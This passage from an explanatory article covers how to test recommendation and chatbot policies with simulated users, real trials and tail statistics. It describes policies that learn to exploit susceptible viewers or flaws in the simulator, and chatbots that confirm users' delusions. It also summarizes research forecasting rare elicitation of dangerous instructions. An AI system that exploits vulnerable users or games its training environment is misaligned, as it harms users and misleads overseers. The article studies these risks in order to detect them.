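Another is to train a classifier on real platform data from each person's first week to predict whose viewing will later rise steeply, then check its predictions on people who weren't in the training data. This may be difficult, since Yang and colleagues' classifier missed most of the likely addicted TikTok users even with their full histories.

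But a policy can increase total viewing even when it predicts poorly who is susceptible, provided that susceptible users respond strongly enough. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 users are susceptible, and that a classifier correctly flags 50 of them along with 1 percent of everyone else, or 999 people. Only about 5 percent of the people it flags are susceptible. If the exploit adds 13 hours of viewing a day for each of the 50 and removes 20 minutes for each of the 999, the policy gains 39,000 minutes and loses about 20,000. Total viewing would fall only if the 999 each watched over 39 minutes less. With the 20-minute loss, there would still be a small net gain if each of the 50 added only seven hours.

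A policy can also try something on a user and continue only if it works. Kasirzadeh and Evans's policy profiles users in roughly this way. YouTube's sidebar adapted to the bots' new viewing habits fast enough to make this feasible on a real platform, although a taste for politics is easier to recognize than a weakness.

Automated accounts can test how a deployed system treats rare users without exposing anyone to harm. The preprint *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with bots that copied users' viewing histories. Mostly far-right histories made up 1.12 percent of the data. A random sample of 125 would have contained one or two, so the researchers deliberately included 93. A company could likewise give test accounts the histories of its heaviest late-night viewers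 and see whether the policy treats those accounts differently. This would reveal what the policy shows such people, but not how they respond.

### Trials with consenting people

A randomized trial is the most direct test of cause. The case study in *WatchLens* (2026) kept the home feed, the available videos and the interface the same for all participants and changed only the recommendations beside each video. When those recommendations favored similar videos, people had longer sessions, and total watch time changed the most. A recommendation policy can therefore lengthen viewing by itself, but a longer session is much less extreme than ten days of escalating use.

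Researchers can also remove a suspected cause instead of adding one. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) found that 76 American users watched less when the researchers turned off autoplay. This design doesn't expose participants to more risk than they already face. Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied rapid belief change by arguing people out of conspiracy theories rather than into them.

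Small trials are unlikely to include the few susceptible people researchers most need to observe. If one person in a thousand is susceptible, a sample of 76 has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one. Researchers would need about 3,000 participants to raise that chance to 95 percent, and more to distinguish a real effect from a chance change in one person's behavior.

Ethics also limits these trials, because researchers should not try to produce a 14-hour viewing day or a delusion to find out whether it is possible. A safer trial would test only the first steps of the exploit. The simulated user's viewing rose from 60 minutes to 78 the next day and 101 the day after, so researchers could look for a similar rise over two days and then stop. They could limit viewing time, check on participants daily and let them leave without losing their payment.

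Even with consent, someone prone to compulsive use may underestimate the risk or find it hard to stop, and a participant who knows the purpose of the trial may resist the feed more than usual. Excluding people with a history of addiction protects them but removes those most likely to respond. If a safe trial finds no effect, that is therefore weak evidence against a rare susceptibility. An effect in ordinary participants would be strong evidence that the exploit is real.

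### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Real trials are scarce, so they should also improve judgments about policies that nobody has tried on people. Roboticists have a method for this. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes a four-legged robot whose gait depends on two adjustable numbers. Gaits optimized in simulation covered an average of 1,294 millimeters in ten seconds in the simulator, but only 411 on the real robot. The simulator modeled slipping feet badly, and the optimizer had found gaits that exploited this error.

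Mouret and colleagues didn't try to perfect the simulator. They trained a model to predict where its results would match reality, using about ten tests on the real robot:

1. They ran a few gaits on the robot and measured how far each real path differed from the simulated one.
2. They fitted a model that predicts this difference for untested gaits from three features of the simulated behavior: distance covered, average height and final direction.
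3. They searched for gaits that covered a long distance in simulation and had a small predicted difference.
4. Every 20 rounds of the search, they tested the gait least like the others on the real robot and updated the model.
5. At the end, they chose the best gait whose predicted match with reality exceeded a set level.

The chosen gaits carried the robot about as far in reality as in simulation, and farther than gaits from any other method in the comparison, including direct optimization on the robot with 20 tests. Later projects have adapted the idea. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020) describes how designers of robots made from living tissue first added noise to discard fragile designs, then used real tests of the rest to constrain later simulations.

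For the video feed, the engineers could test a few mild policies on consenting viewers and compare their viewing with the simulator's predictions. A model might then learn that the simulator is accurate for sessions under two hours but not longer ones, or for familiar mixes of videos but not new ones. A simulated 14-hour session far outside the range where the simulator is accurate would deserve little trust as a forecast.

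An extreme simulated response that matches real behavior poorly might still point to a genuine susceptibility, because a poor match shows only that the simulator is unreliable in that region. The robotics method avoids such regions because it is designed to find a gait that works. It missed the best real gait, which covered about 1,500 millimeters, about the same distance as the best simulated gait. Safety engineers are looking for failures, so they should run more of their tests in the regions where the simulator is unreliable.

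People also differ from one another in a way that repeated trials of one robot do not. Ten trials with typical viewers would train the model to treat the simulator's prediction as exaggerated, even if it were right for one viewer in a thousand. The engineers would need to recruit, under the same safeguards, some participants whose histories resemble the simulated user's and fit a separate model for them.

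## Do simulators built from language models contain extreme users at all?

Repeating an exploit on a second set of simulated users can confirm it only if some of those users are susceptible. A simulator made of equations may produce an extreme user because of one badly chosen coefficient. A simulator built on a language model tends to leave extreme users out, because companies train most language models to be polite and agreeable, and the models often play customers the same way. If a test with such users finds no extreme responses, the policy may be harmless, or the simulator may not include any users it could harm.

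### Precision and recall

A simulator has low precision if it shows behavior that real people rarely show, as with the viewer who never tires. It has low recall if it lacks behavior that real people do show, as when nobody in a simulated population ever loses a night's sleep to a video feed.

A plausibility filter can improve only precision, and it can lower recall, because it removes simulated users and can't add any. Suppose that 1,000 simulated viewers include ten who watch for more than ten hours a day, eight because of a bug and two because they respond as some real people would. Discarding all ten raises precision, the share of simulated viewers who behave like real people, from 99.2 to 100 percent, but it also discards the only two who could have revealed the exploit. If such people make up 0.2 percent of the real population, recall falls by just 0.2 percentage points, so an engineer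 watching both metrics would think the filter had done well.

### How far simulated conversations differ from real ones

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, estimated both kinds of error for 24 simulators. Of these, 22 were general-purpose language models and two were models that researchers had trained to imitate users. The real conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million exchanges between people and chatbots. The researchers sampled 5,000 about coding and 5,000 about writing, then gave each simulator the goal of each real user and had it pursue that goal with a chatbot. They compared the results in four steps:

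1. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests, supplied background and reacted to answers.
2. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 clusters of similar behavior.
4. Two formulas compare how often real and simulated users fall into each cluster.

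The clusters seem meaningful to people. Annotators who saw two descriptions from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 86.7 percent of the time.

The formulas are two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, then

forward KL = the sum over all clusters of P(c) · log[P(c)/Q(c)]

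backward KL = the sum over all clusters of Q(c) · log[Q(c)/P(c)]

Forward KL weights each cluster by its share of real users, so a high value means low recall. Backward KL uses the share of simulated users instead, so a high value means low precision. Suppose 20 percent of real users but only 2 percent of simulated users are curt. With natural logarithms, that cluster adds 0.2 × log(10), or 0.46, to forward KL and slightly reduces backward KL. Swapping the two percentages would reverse these effects.

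Two samples of real users never match exactly, so Mehri and colleagues also compared real conversations with similar ones by other real people. That gives a baseline for the simulators:

| Compared with real users | Coding, forward | Coding, backward | Writing, forward | Writing, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.471 |
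| GPT-5.4 | 0.261 | 0.265 | 0.482 | 0.489 |
| UserLM-8b (trained to imitate users) | 0.328 | 0.388 | 0.392 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (highest of the 24) | 0.584 | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.642 |

The best forward score for coding is about ten times the baseline, and the gap is wider for writing. UserLM-8b has the best writing scores, but its developers trained it on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations. A simple classifier using only the numerical form of the descriptions could separate real users from simulated ones with at least 91 percent accuracy for every simulator.

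Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two closest matches to real users on coding, made both kinds of error. It rarely produced the terse, businesslike users who give a chatbot orders, and it produced too many friendly, grateful users who were careful to say goodbye. Training language models to be pleasant assistants may be part of the cause. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model resembled real users more closely before that training than after it, though one small model is weak evidence.

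Mixing simulators helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation cut forward KL on coding to 0.236. Combining two simulators that behaved alike did not help, and many of the 24 were alike.

These results provide little evidence about compulsion or delusion, because people who want working code or a finished cover letter have few opportunities to show either. The simulated conversations also had a maximum length, so no user in them could have exchanged 20,000 messages with a chatbot.

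Even with better data, a good forward KL score would not show that a simulator contains extreme users. If one real user in 1,000 behaves in some way and only one simulated user in 100,000 does, the shortfall adds less than 0.005 to forward KL, about a fifth of the difference between two groups of real people. The clusters are also too coarse to isolate rare behavior. With 5,000 real conversations in 500 clusters, the average cluster holds ten, and five unusual conversations would probably end up in a cluster with more ordinary ones.

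### Customers who rarely complain

The customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports the same conclusion. About 29 percent of the human participants' messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also polite about three times as often. Human participants sometimes told the service agent that its answer was ridiculous, whereas simulated customers tended to try a different approach without complaining. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

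When GPT-5.1 and the human participants rated the same conversations, their ratings also differed. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness higher by 55 percent of the scale's length and its overall quality higher by 18 percent. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task, so the bias seems limited to how pleasant the service felt.

Overly cooperative simulated customers can cause false alarms, but they can also hide an exploit. If every simulated customer is calm and self-possessed, an exploit that works only on desperate or dependent people will earn no extra reward in simulation. The policy won't learn it, so the engineers won't see it until the system learns from real users.

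The human data also have a gap, because the participants were only playing customers. None had lost their own money or missed a real flight, so actual customers probably get angrier than they did.

It is also hard to know which simulator to trust. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, came close to the best score in Mehri and colleagues' coding test, with a forward KL of 0.268, but in the customer-service comparison it scored only 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to people, far below the leading simulator's 76. Prompting a simulator to be more realistic doesn't reliably help either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some features became more human, but its overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a smaller set of 50 tasks.

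### Covering the whole range of people

If a language model won't produce unusual people by itself, researchers can try to add them deliberately. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) describe a Google DeepMind method for doing this. They argue that most simulated populations are built with the wrong goal, because a population that matches real people on average can leave out almost everyone who is rare. For stress tests, they prefer a population that covers the whole range of traits and opinions, even if its extreme members are far more common than in reality. Engineers can resample such a population to restore realistic proportions, but resampling can't add kinds of people who were never included.

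A persona generator is a program that takes a short description of a setting, such as "clients of food delivery apps in London", and a few traits that should vary. It then uses a language model to write descriptions of people, or personas. Paglieri and colleagues didn't write the final program by hand. They improved it through repeated trials:

1. The program first decides where each of 25 people should fall on each trait, then expands each one into a full persona.
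2. A language model plays each persona and answers a questionnaire about the traits on five-point scales, which gives the persona a position in a space with one dimension per trait.
3. Six measures score how well the 25 positions fill that space. One of them is the size of the largest empty region.
4. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite computer code, alters the program and keeps the versions that score best.

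The search ran for 500 rounds. Because the search changed the program rather than individual personas, the result also works in settings that the search did not use. On ten new questionnaires, the best program filled 82 percent of the available space. Random draws from Nemotron Personas, a collection that matches US demographics, filled 73 percent.

A program rewarded for variety might invent people who could not exist. To check for this, Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people who had taken the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire:

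| How the personas were made | Personas within the human range | Human range covered |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| Prompts that another language model designed for variety | 100% | 54.1% |
| Nemotron Personas | 100% | 51.5% |
| Invented childhood and later memories | 100% | 44.0% |
| A name and nothing else | 100% | 28.1% |

Giving the model only a name produced perfect precision and very poor recall. A plausibility filter would discard nothing from that population, although the population is missing over 70 percent of the human range. The evolved generator covered the most of that range, and was the only method to produce anyone outside it. Including unusual people may require accepting some loss of precision.

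The evolved generator still missed more than a third of the range, which covers only personality as measured by questionnaires. A persona can give the most extreme answer to every question about anxiety and still turn off a video feed after half an hour. The generator also varies only the traits someone has named, so personas may not differ in how hard they find it to stop unless someone lists that trait. The questionnaires also don't test how a persona changes, because the researchers cleared its memory after every question. Some of the variety does seem to carry over into behavior. When the researchers had personas argue after a simulated car crash, those from the evolved generator sometimes lost their tempers, while those from the other methods stayed polite even when their cars were badly damaged.

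### When a real person falls outside the recorded range

The 2 percent of personas outside the human range could still represent possible people. The nearest-neighbor check puts a persona out of range if no recorded person's answers are close enough to the persona's, so it would also reject a real person who was rarer than anyone in the sample.

For example, if one person in 10,000 has a certain combination of traits, a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 10 percent chance of including anyone with it. The check would therefore reject a real person with those traits about nine times out of ten, unless someone else in the sample happened to give similar answers. A larger sample would help, but any sample will miss some rare people, and estimating how many requires different methods.

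The sample can also leave out people for reasons other than chance. These 1,000 responses came from an online personality test, and someone having a delusional episode may be less likely than others to complete one. A check against recorded viewing histories would have the same problem if heavy users declined to donate theirs.

### Simulated patients and other vulnerable users

Some researchers build the rare users directly from documented cases or clinical theory. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, collected 40 reports of real people whose delusions a chatbot had reinforced. They extracted common vulnerabilities, triggers and patterns of escalation, and had a language model recombine these into 30 fictional people. Some believe that an AI is sentient or godlike, some depend on one emotionally, and others think they have received a spiritual revelation.

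Each conversation lasts 16 turns and moves through four phases, from no distress to thoughts of harming oneself or others. Every fictional person also appears in a matched version with the same distress but no delusion. Three smaller open models confirmed the delusion in 53 to 61 percent of their replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in under 5 percent.

That is useful evidence about chatbots but not about how people change, because the simulated user's distress moves through its phases on a fixed schedule whether the chatbot is careful or reckless. Two raters with training in clinical psychology checked only whether the messages showed the intended level of distress and the intended presence or absence of delusion. Their agreement with the intended labels was high for distress and moderate for delusion.

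*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents 30 simulated users based on clinical descriptions instead of individual cases. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or mania, with one of six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as approval for a risky plan. In 488 ratings, 27 clinicians gave the exchanges an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism. They said 44 percent read as genuine and only 1 percent as clearly artificial.

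The language model playing these users was also tasked with steering the chatbot toward an unsafe reply, so the conversations can show that a failure is possible but not how often real patients would encounter it. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that 30 profiles can't represent everyone with a mental illness and treat their results as a minimum level of risk. This is reasonable for the range of failures, since real patients are more varied than the profiles, but less safe for how often failures occur, because few real patients try to make a chatbot misbehave.

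Another approach uses people's own writing. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, took the Reddit histories of 1,166 people who had posted often in forums about paranoia, hallucinations and similar experiences. For each person, they gave GPT-5-nano five old posts and asked it to continue in the same style through a 34-turn conversation with a chatbot. As the conversations went on, the simulated users' language became more like the posts in those forums, as measured by a classifier. This did not happen with simulated users based on people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering.

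Shimgekar and colleagues showed that each simulated user wrote more like its own source than like another person from the same matched group. But this similarity doesn't show that the simulated users change as their sources would. The posts predate ChatGPT, so they contain no record of how these people responded to a chatbot. The growth in delusion-related language could come from the chatbot's influence, or from GPT-5-nano's tendency to elaborate on whatever theme it is given. The researchers make no clinical claims.

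### Modeling the mechanism

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to represent the causes of a patient's behavior as well as the behavior itself. It uses 516 psychotherapy cases published in a medical journal. One model, the Observer, turns a patient's profile into a network in which arrows connect events, thoughts, emotions, behaviors and physical sensations. In one patient's network, anxiety might lead to avoiding other people, which increases isolation, which in turn increases anxiety. Another model, the Actor, plays the patient according to the network. Some of the network's connections are hidden at first and may come out later in the conversation.

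Li and colleagues train the Actor by having it talk with a simulated therapist. The Observer then tries to reconstruct the Actor's network from the conversation alone, and training favors conversations from which it recovers more of the original. This rewards the Actor for behaving consistently with its network, even if that network is wrong. Language models derived the networks from case reports, not from measurements of how a patient's anxiety changed after each conversation.

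Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients for 15 minutes each. *SimAI* received the highest average rating for authenticity (4.60 out of 5) but scored only 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best competitor. Li and colleagues warn that the ratings don't establish that the networks match the causes of behavior in real patients.

### What clinicians can and cannot judge

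Experts who approve a transcript confirm that it resembles conversations they have had. They see only one way the conversation could go, but testing a policy depends on the others, where the chatbot says something different.

Suppose two simulated patients are both convinced that strangers are following them. One becomes more certain whenever the chatbot agrees, while the other becomes more certain every four messages, whatever the chatbot says. With a chatbot that always agrees, they could produce the same transcript, and a clinician would have to rate them the same. If the chatbot began to question the belief, only the first patient would calm down, so an engineer using the second would conclude that this safer policy makes no difference.

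Expert disapproval is uncertain evidence too. Li and colleagues suggest that *SimAI*'s lower score for staying in role may reflect its more varied behavior, some of which was plausible but not what the interviewers expected from that patient. Some people in Moore and colleagues' chat logs spent months developing a theory of physics with a chatbot, and a clinician who has treated hundreds of people may never have met anyone who did that. If engineers discard every simulated patient whom experts find unconvincing, they are filtering for plausibility based on the patients those experts have seen.

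Testing the mechanism requires records of how the same people change over time, and Li and colleagues call for comparing simulated users with such records. Researchers could take real conversations up to the point where the chatbot either agreed with a false belief or questioned it, then see whether simulated users respond to each reply as the real users did. The comparison would need many people, since someone whose chatbot questions a belief may already have been doubting it.

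## Why do ordinary outlier rules fail on human behavior?

Engineers who don't want to rely on expert impressions can use a numerical rule to decide which simulated responses are too extreme. A common rule discards any value more than three standard deviations above the mean. This works well for measurements that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but daily app use doesn't, because most people use an app a little and a few use it for many hours.

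### The same day under two curves

Suppose, with invented figures, that daily use of a video feed follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the hours follows a bell curve. The median is 1 hour, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.9. Long days pull the mean up to about 1.5 hours, and the standard deviation of the hours themselves is about 1.7. The three-standard-deviation rule therefore discards every day above about 6.5 hours, which removes nearly 2 percent of the days even though all of them are real.

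The two curves disagree more and more as the days get longer. Here the normal curve has the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal one:

| Use in one day | Probability under the normal curve | Probability under the lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6.5 hours | 0.13% | 1.9% |
| More than 10 hours | 2 in 10 million | 0.5% |
| More than 14 hours | 4 in 10^14 | 0.17% |

On a service with 100 million daily users, the normal curve implies one 14-hour day about every 650 years, while the lognormal curve implies about 170,000 every day. An engineer who assumed the normal curve would call the 14-hour user impossible without any evidence from human behavior.

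Even without extreme data, the normal curve is visibly wrong, because it implies that about 19 percent of days fall below zero hours. Applying the three-standard-deviation rule to the logarithms of the hours instead raises the cutoff to 14.9 hours, so the 14-hour day is kept. But the lognormal curve is also an assumption, and a curve that fits ordinary days well can still be wrong about the longest ones.

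### Other common rules

In *Outliers*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Dudley (2005) explains another weakness of the mean and standard deviation. An extreme value inflates the standard deviation that the engineer then uses to judge it. If nine viewers watch for 1 hour and a tenth watches for 23, the mean is 3.2 hours and the standard deviation is 7. The tenth viewer is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and passes the test, as would any value in a sample of ten.

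A popular alternative uses quartiles, which a few extreme values barely affect. One version discards any value more than three times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) beyond the nearest quartile. In normally distributed data, this removes about one high value in a million. In the lognormal viewing times, it removes all days above 5.7 hours, which is 2.7 percent of days and more than the rule it replaces would remove.

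Dudley uses rainfall to show how badly a quartile-based rule can fail. Where at least three-quarters of days are dry, both quartiles are zero, so the rule labels any rain an outlier. If someone opens an app once a week, the rule would likewise label each day they use it an outlier. Dudley suggests comparing a very wet day with the 10 or 20 wettest days of a typical year instead, and concludes that no single numerical rule works in every case.

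Formal statistical tests have the same problem if they assume a normal curve. GraphPad's *Advice*, a guide from a statistics software maker, applies a standard procedure called Grubbs' test to four samples drawn from lognormal distributions. The test finds outliers in three of them, although none of the samples contains an error. Statisticians have built tests for other distributions. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) covers Pareto distributions, in which the probability of exceeding a value falls as a power of that value, as it roughly does for the sizes of earthquakes and wars. Even the right test only identifies values that are improbable under its assumed distribution, and it can't show whether a person produced them.

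### Outlier-prone and outlier-resistant distributions

In 1971, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott distinguished families of distributions that tend to produce apparent outliers from those that don't. They compared the gap between the largest and second-largest values in a sample with the spread of all the values below the largest. The normal family is outlier-resistant because the chance of a large relative gap doesn't depend on the mean or standard deviation. In the lognormal family, a gap of any relative size becomes almost certain if the standard deviation of the logarithm is large enough, which makes the family outlier-prone.

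If we drew 1,000 days of invented viewing times from the normal curve, the longest day would typically be about 6.9 hours and the next longest 6.4. If we drew them from the lognormal curve, the two longest would typically be about 18 and 14 hours. We should therefore expect lognormal data to include a single extreme day that is hours longer than any other.

Bryson (1974), in *Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, proposes a definition that engineers can check in their logs. The average excess is how far the days above some level exceed it on average. If the average excess keeps growing as the level rises, the tail is heavy. In the lognormal example, days above 1 hour exceed it by 1.4 hours on average, and days above 6 hours by 2.9. Under the normal curve, the average excess falls from 1.5 hours to half an hour between the same levels.

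### When is an extreme value an error?

The choice of distribution also affects how much one extreme value changes the estimate of a person's typical behavior. Suppose someone watches for exactly 1 hour on nine days and for 14 hours on the tenth. Under a normal model, the best estimate of their typical day is the mean, 2.3 hours, which matches none of the ten days. A Student's t distribution is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, so it allows for occasional extreme days. With three degrees of freedom and a scale of half an hour, it gives an estimate within a minute of 1 hour, because one extreme day is weak evidence about the others under this model.

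Bayesian statisticians, including Anthony O'Hagan, have studied this effect since the 1970s. Andrade and O'Hagan (2011) explain that heavy-tailed models can reject an outlier, while light-tailed models cannot. Rejection here means only that the value loses influence on the estimate of a typical day. The value stays in the data as evidence of how often long days occur, whereas a plausibility filter that deletes the day removes that evidence.

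A model can also reject an outlier only partially. *Robust heavy-tailed versions of generalized linear models with applications in actuarial science* (2023) treats an outlier as a source of information that conflicts with the others. It cites an earlier proof that tails like those of the t distribution are not heavy enough to remove an outlier's influence entirely, at least when the model must estimate both the center and the spread.

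To judge whether the 14-hour day is an error, an engineer needs to model both errors and people. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes mixture models, which can combine the two by giving outliers their own distribution. Suppose a fault corrupts one daily record in 1,000, and a corrupted record is equally likely to show any length from 0 to 24 hours. A 14-hour record then has about a 9 percent chance of being an error if real days follow the lognormal curve, but a chance of over 99.999 percent if they follow the normal curve.

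We should assume a higher error rate for simulated users, because training steers a policy toward the simulator's mistakes. If faults produce one simulated day in 20, the chance that the 14-hour day is an artifact rises to 84 percent, even under the lognormal curve, whose heavy tail allows for such days.

### Estimating the tail from the longest days

Rather than trust a curve fitted mostly to ordinary days, engineers can fit one only to the longest days. Hydrologists use this approach, called peaks over threshold, to estimate how often rivers will flood. For the video feed it would have four steps:

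1. Choose a high level u, such as 6 hours, and calculate q, the share of days above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those days to get the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses.
4. Use the fitted curve to estimate the share of days above a higher value x.

The estimate in the last step is

P(X > x) = q · [1 + ξ(x − u)/s]^(−1/ξ)

where s is the scale, which stretches or shrinks the tail, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is its shape. The reason for using this curve is a theorem that Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved in the 1970s. For a very wide range of distributions, the excesses over a level come closer and closer to a generalized Pareto distribution as the level rises, so engineers don't need to know the curve that ordinary days follow.

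The shape parameter ξ determines how quickly extreme values become rare. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes q · exp(−(x − u)/s), and each additional hour reduces the probability by the same proportion. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each additional hour reduces the probability by a smaller proportion than the hour before. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − s/ξ, and the formula gives anything longer a probability of zero.

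Suppose that 200 of 10,000 recorded days exceed 6 hours, and that the fit gives a scale of 2.5 hours and a shape of 0.1. The estimated share of days above 14 hours is

0.02 × (1 + 0.1 × 8/2.5)^(−10) = 0.02 × 1.32^(−10), or about 0.12 percent.

That is 12 days in 10,000. With the same scale, a shape of −0.1 would give 4 and a shape of 0.3 would give 21. The result therefore depends on a parameter that is hard to estimate from a few excesses. The standard error of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses, and the usual large-sample approximation gives these ranges:

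| Data | 95% range for the shape | 95% range for days above 14 hours, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 excesses in 10,000 days | −0.05 to 0.25 | 8 to 19 |
| 20 excesses in 1,000 days | −0.4 to 0.6 | 3 to 50 |

With 20 excesses, engineers can't tell whether the tail has an upper limit, and the approximation also becomes unreliable. Both ranges assume the days are independent. If the 200 long days came from a dozen people, the engineers would know much less about the population than the first row implies.

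A lower level gives more excesses but includes more ordinary days, for which the theorem's approximation may be poor. Bryson's average excess increases in a straight line for a family of Pareto distributions, so engineers can plot it against the level and choose the lowest level above which the line looks straight. The right-hand end of the plot jumps around because it depends on a handful of days, so they should repeat the estimate at several levels and see whether it changes much.

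### The rule of three

Engineers can fit the tail of a usage distribution only if their data include some long days. If a search of usage logs from n people finds no cases, they can still use 3/n as the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the same rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

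If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n independent people is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no cases is below 5 percent.

A company that studies 3,000 randomly chosen users and finds no one with a 14-hour day can't rule out a rate of 0.1 percent, which would be 100,000 people on a service with 100 million users. To lower that upper limit to 1,000 people, the company would need to find no cases among 300,000 users. The limit also applies only to the period studied, so a company that finds no cases in a week still doesn't know how many people would have a 14-hour day during a year.

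The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them. It recommends Bayesian estimates that use everything already known about the rate. When nothing is known, one common prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 3,000 people without a case, this prior gives an average estimate of 1 in 3,002, or about 33,000 of the 100 million users. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 17,000. Evidence from similar services could narrow the gap between these estimates. If it suggested a rate of about 1 in 10,000, and the company gave it as much weight as 10,000 observed users, the estimate would be about 7,700 people.

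*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several cautious limits makes the result far more pessimistic than any one of them. Suppose one study finds no susceptible people, another finds no case of the policy showing them the harmful content, and the upper limit from each study has about a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the two rates are independent and the engineers start with no view about either, the product of the limits has about a 0.8 percent chance of being too low. That may be reasonable if a missed exploit would be terrible, but engineers should choose that much caution deliberately.

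### Forecasting rare behavior in language models

AI developers already use extreme-value methods for a related problem. A language model can behave well on a thousand test queries and badly on one of the billions it receives after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate that risk from small tests. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behavior. A query that produces dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts would usually pass a single test, but measuring its elicitation probability would expose the risk.

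The highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably with the number of queries. If only one query in n has an elicitation probability of p or higher, then −log p shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top query in 100 has a p of 0.1 percent and the top query in 1,000 has a p of 1 percent. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one-third. Two more drops of one-third put the top query in 10,000 at about 5 percent and the top query in 100,000 at about 13 percent. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to only the ten highest values in the test set.

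The tests mainly used queries that sought instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time across all settings, and 86 percent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A baseline that fitted a lognormal distribution to −log p for all the test queries underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method, which used only the top ten. A curve that describes typical queries well can therefore be badly wrong about the worst ones, and the lognormal curve for viewing times could fail at the extremes in the same way.

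The gap was wider when Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query would exceed a set danger level that no test query had reached. The lognormal baseline was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, and the top-ten method by a factor of six or seven. The top-ten method's error is still large, but a developer can allow for an error that size.

Engineers could adapt the method by running the same policy many times with each simulated user and recording how often a 14-hour day occurs. A user who reaches 14 hours in one of 500 runs would count as a warning, even if a single run looked normal. The forecast would cover a larger population from the same simulator, so it would carry over any errors in the simulator.

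The method also assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and a fit to ten values is sensitive to which queries are sampled. Jones and colleagues discuss searching for bad behavior with an optimizer instead, but warn that it can find cases too rare to come up in practice. A policy trained on simulated users is such an optimizer. It can discover a combination of user and content that hardly anyone would encounter by chance, but after release it may select for that combination, so rarity under random sampling is no protection.

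### What the estimates leave out

Viewing time can't exceed 24 hours a day, but the lognormal curve has no upper limit. In the example, it puts about one day in 5,000 above 24 hours, which is roughly one in eight of the days it puts above 14. Engineers can instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution with a negative shape chosen to end the tail at 24 hours. With the same average excess as before, this lowers the estimate for 14-hour days from 12 in 10,000 to 8. The limit has little effect on the estimate at 14 hours but much more at 22.

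A quantity with an upper limit can't strictly have a heavy tail, but it can still produce extreme outliers. Klebanov and Volchenkova (2018) argue in *Outliers and The Ostensibly Heavy Tails* that outliers typically arise from distributions with limits. If 99 percent of daily usage totals are 1 hour and 1 percent are 20 hours, no total exceeds the 24-hour limit, yet the 20-hour totals are about ten standard deviations above the mean.

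That example also mixes two kinds of day, and real populations include many kinds of people. The lognormal curve puts 0.17 percent of user-days above 14 hours. If everyone had the same habits and each day were independent, 46 percent of users would have at least one such day in a year. If the same people had such days every day, only 0.17 percent of users would. A single curve for all user-days can't distinguish these populations. It can also miss a small susceptible group, because the days just above 6 hours may come mostly from ordinary people with time to spare. Engineers would have to fit the tail separately for different kinds of user, which leaves fewer days above the threshold for each fit.

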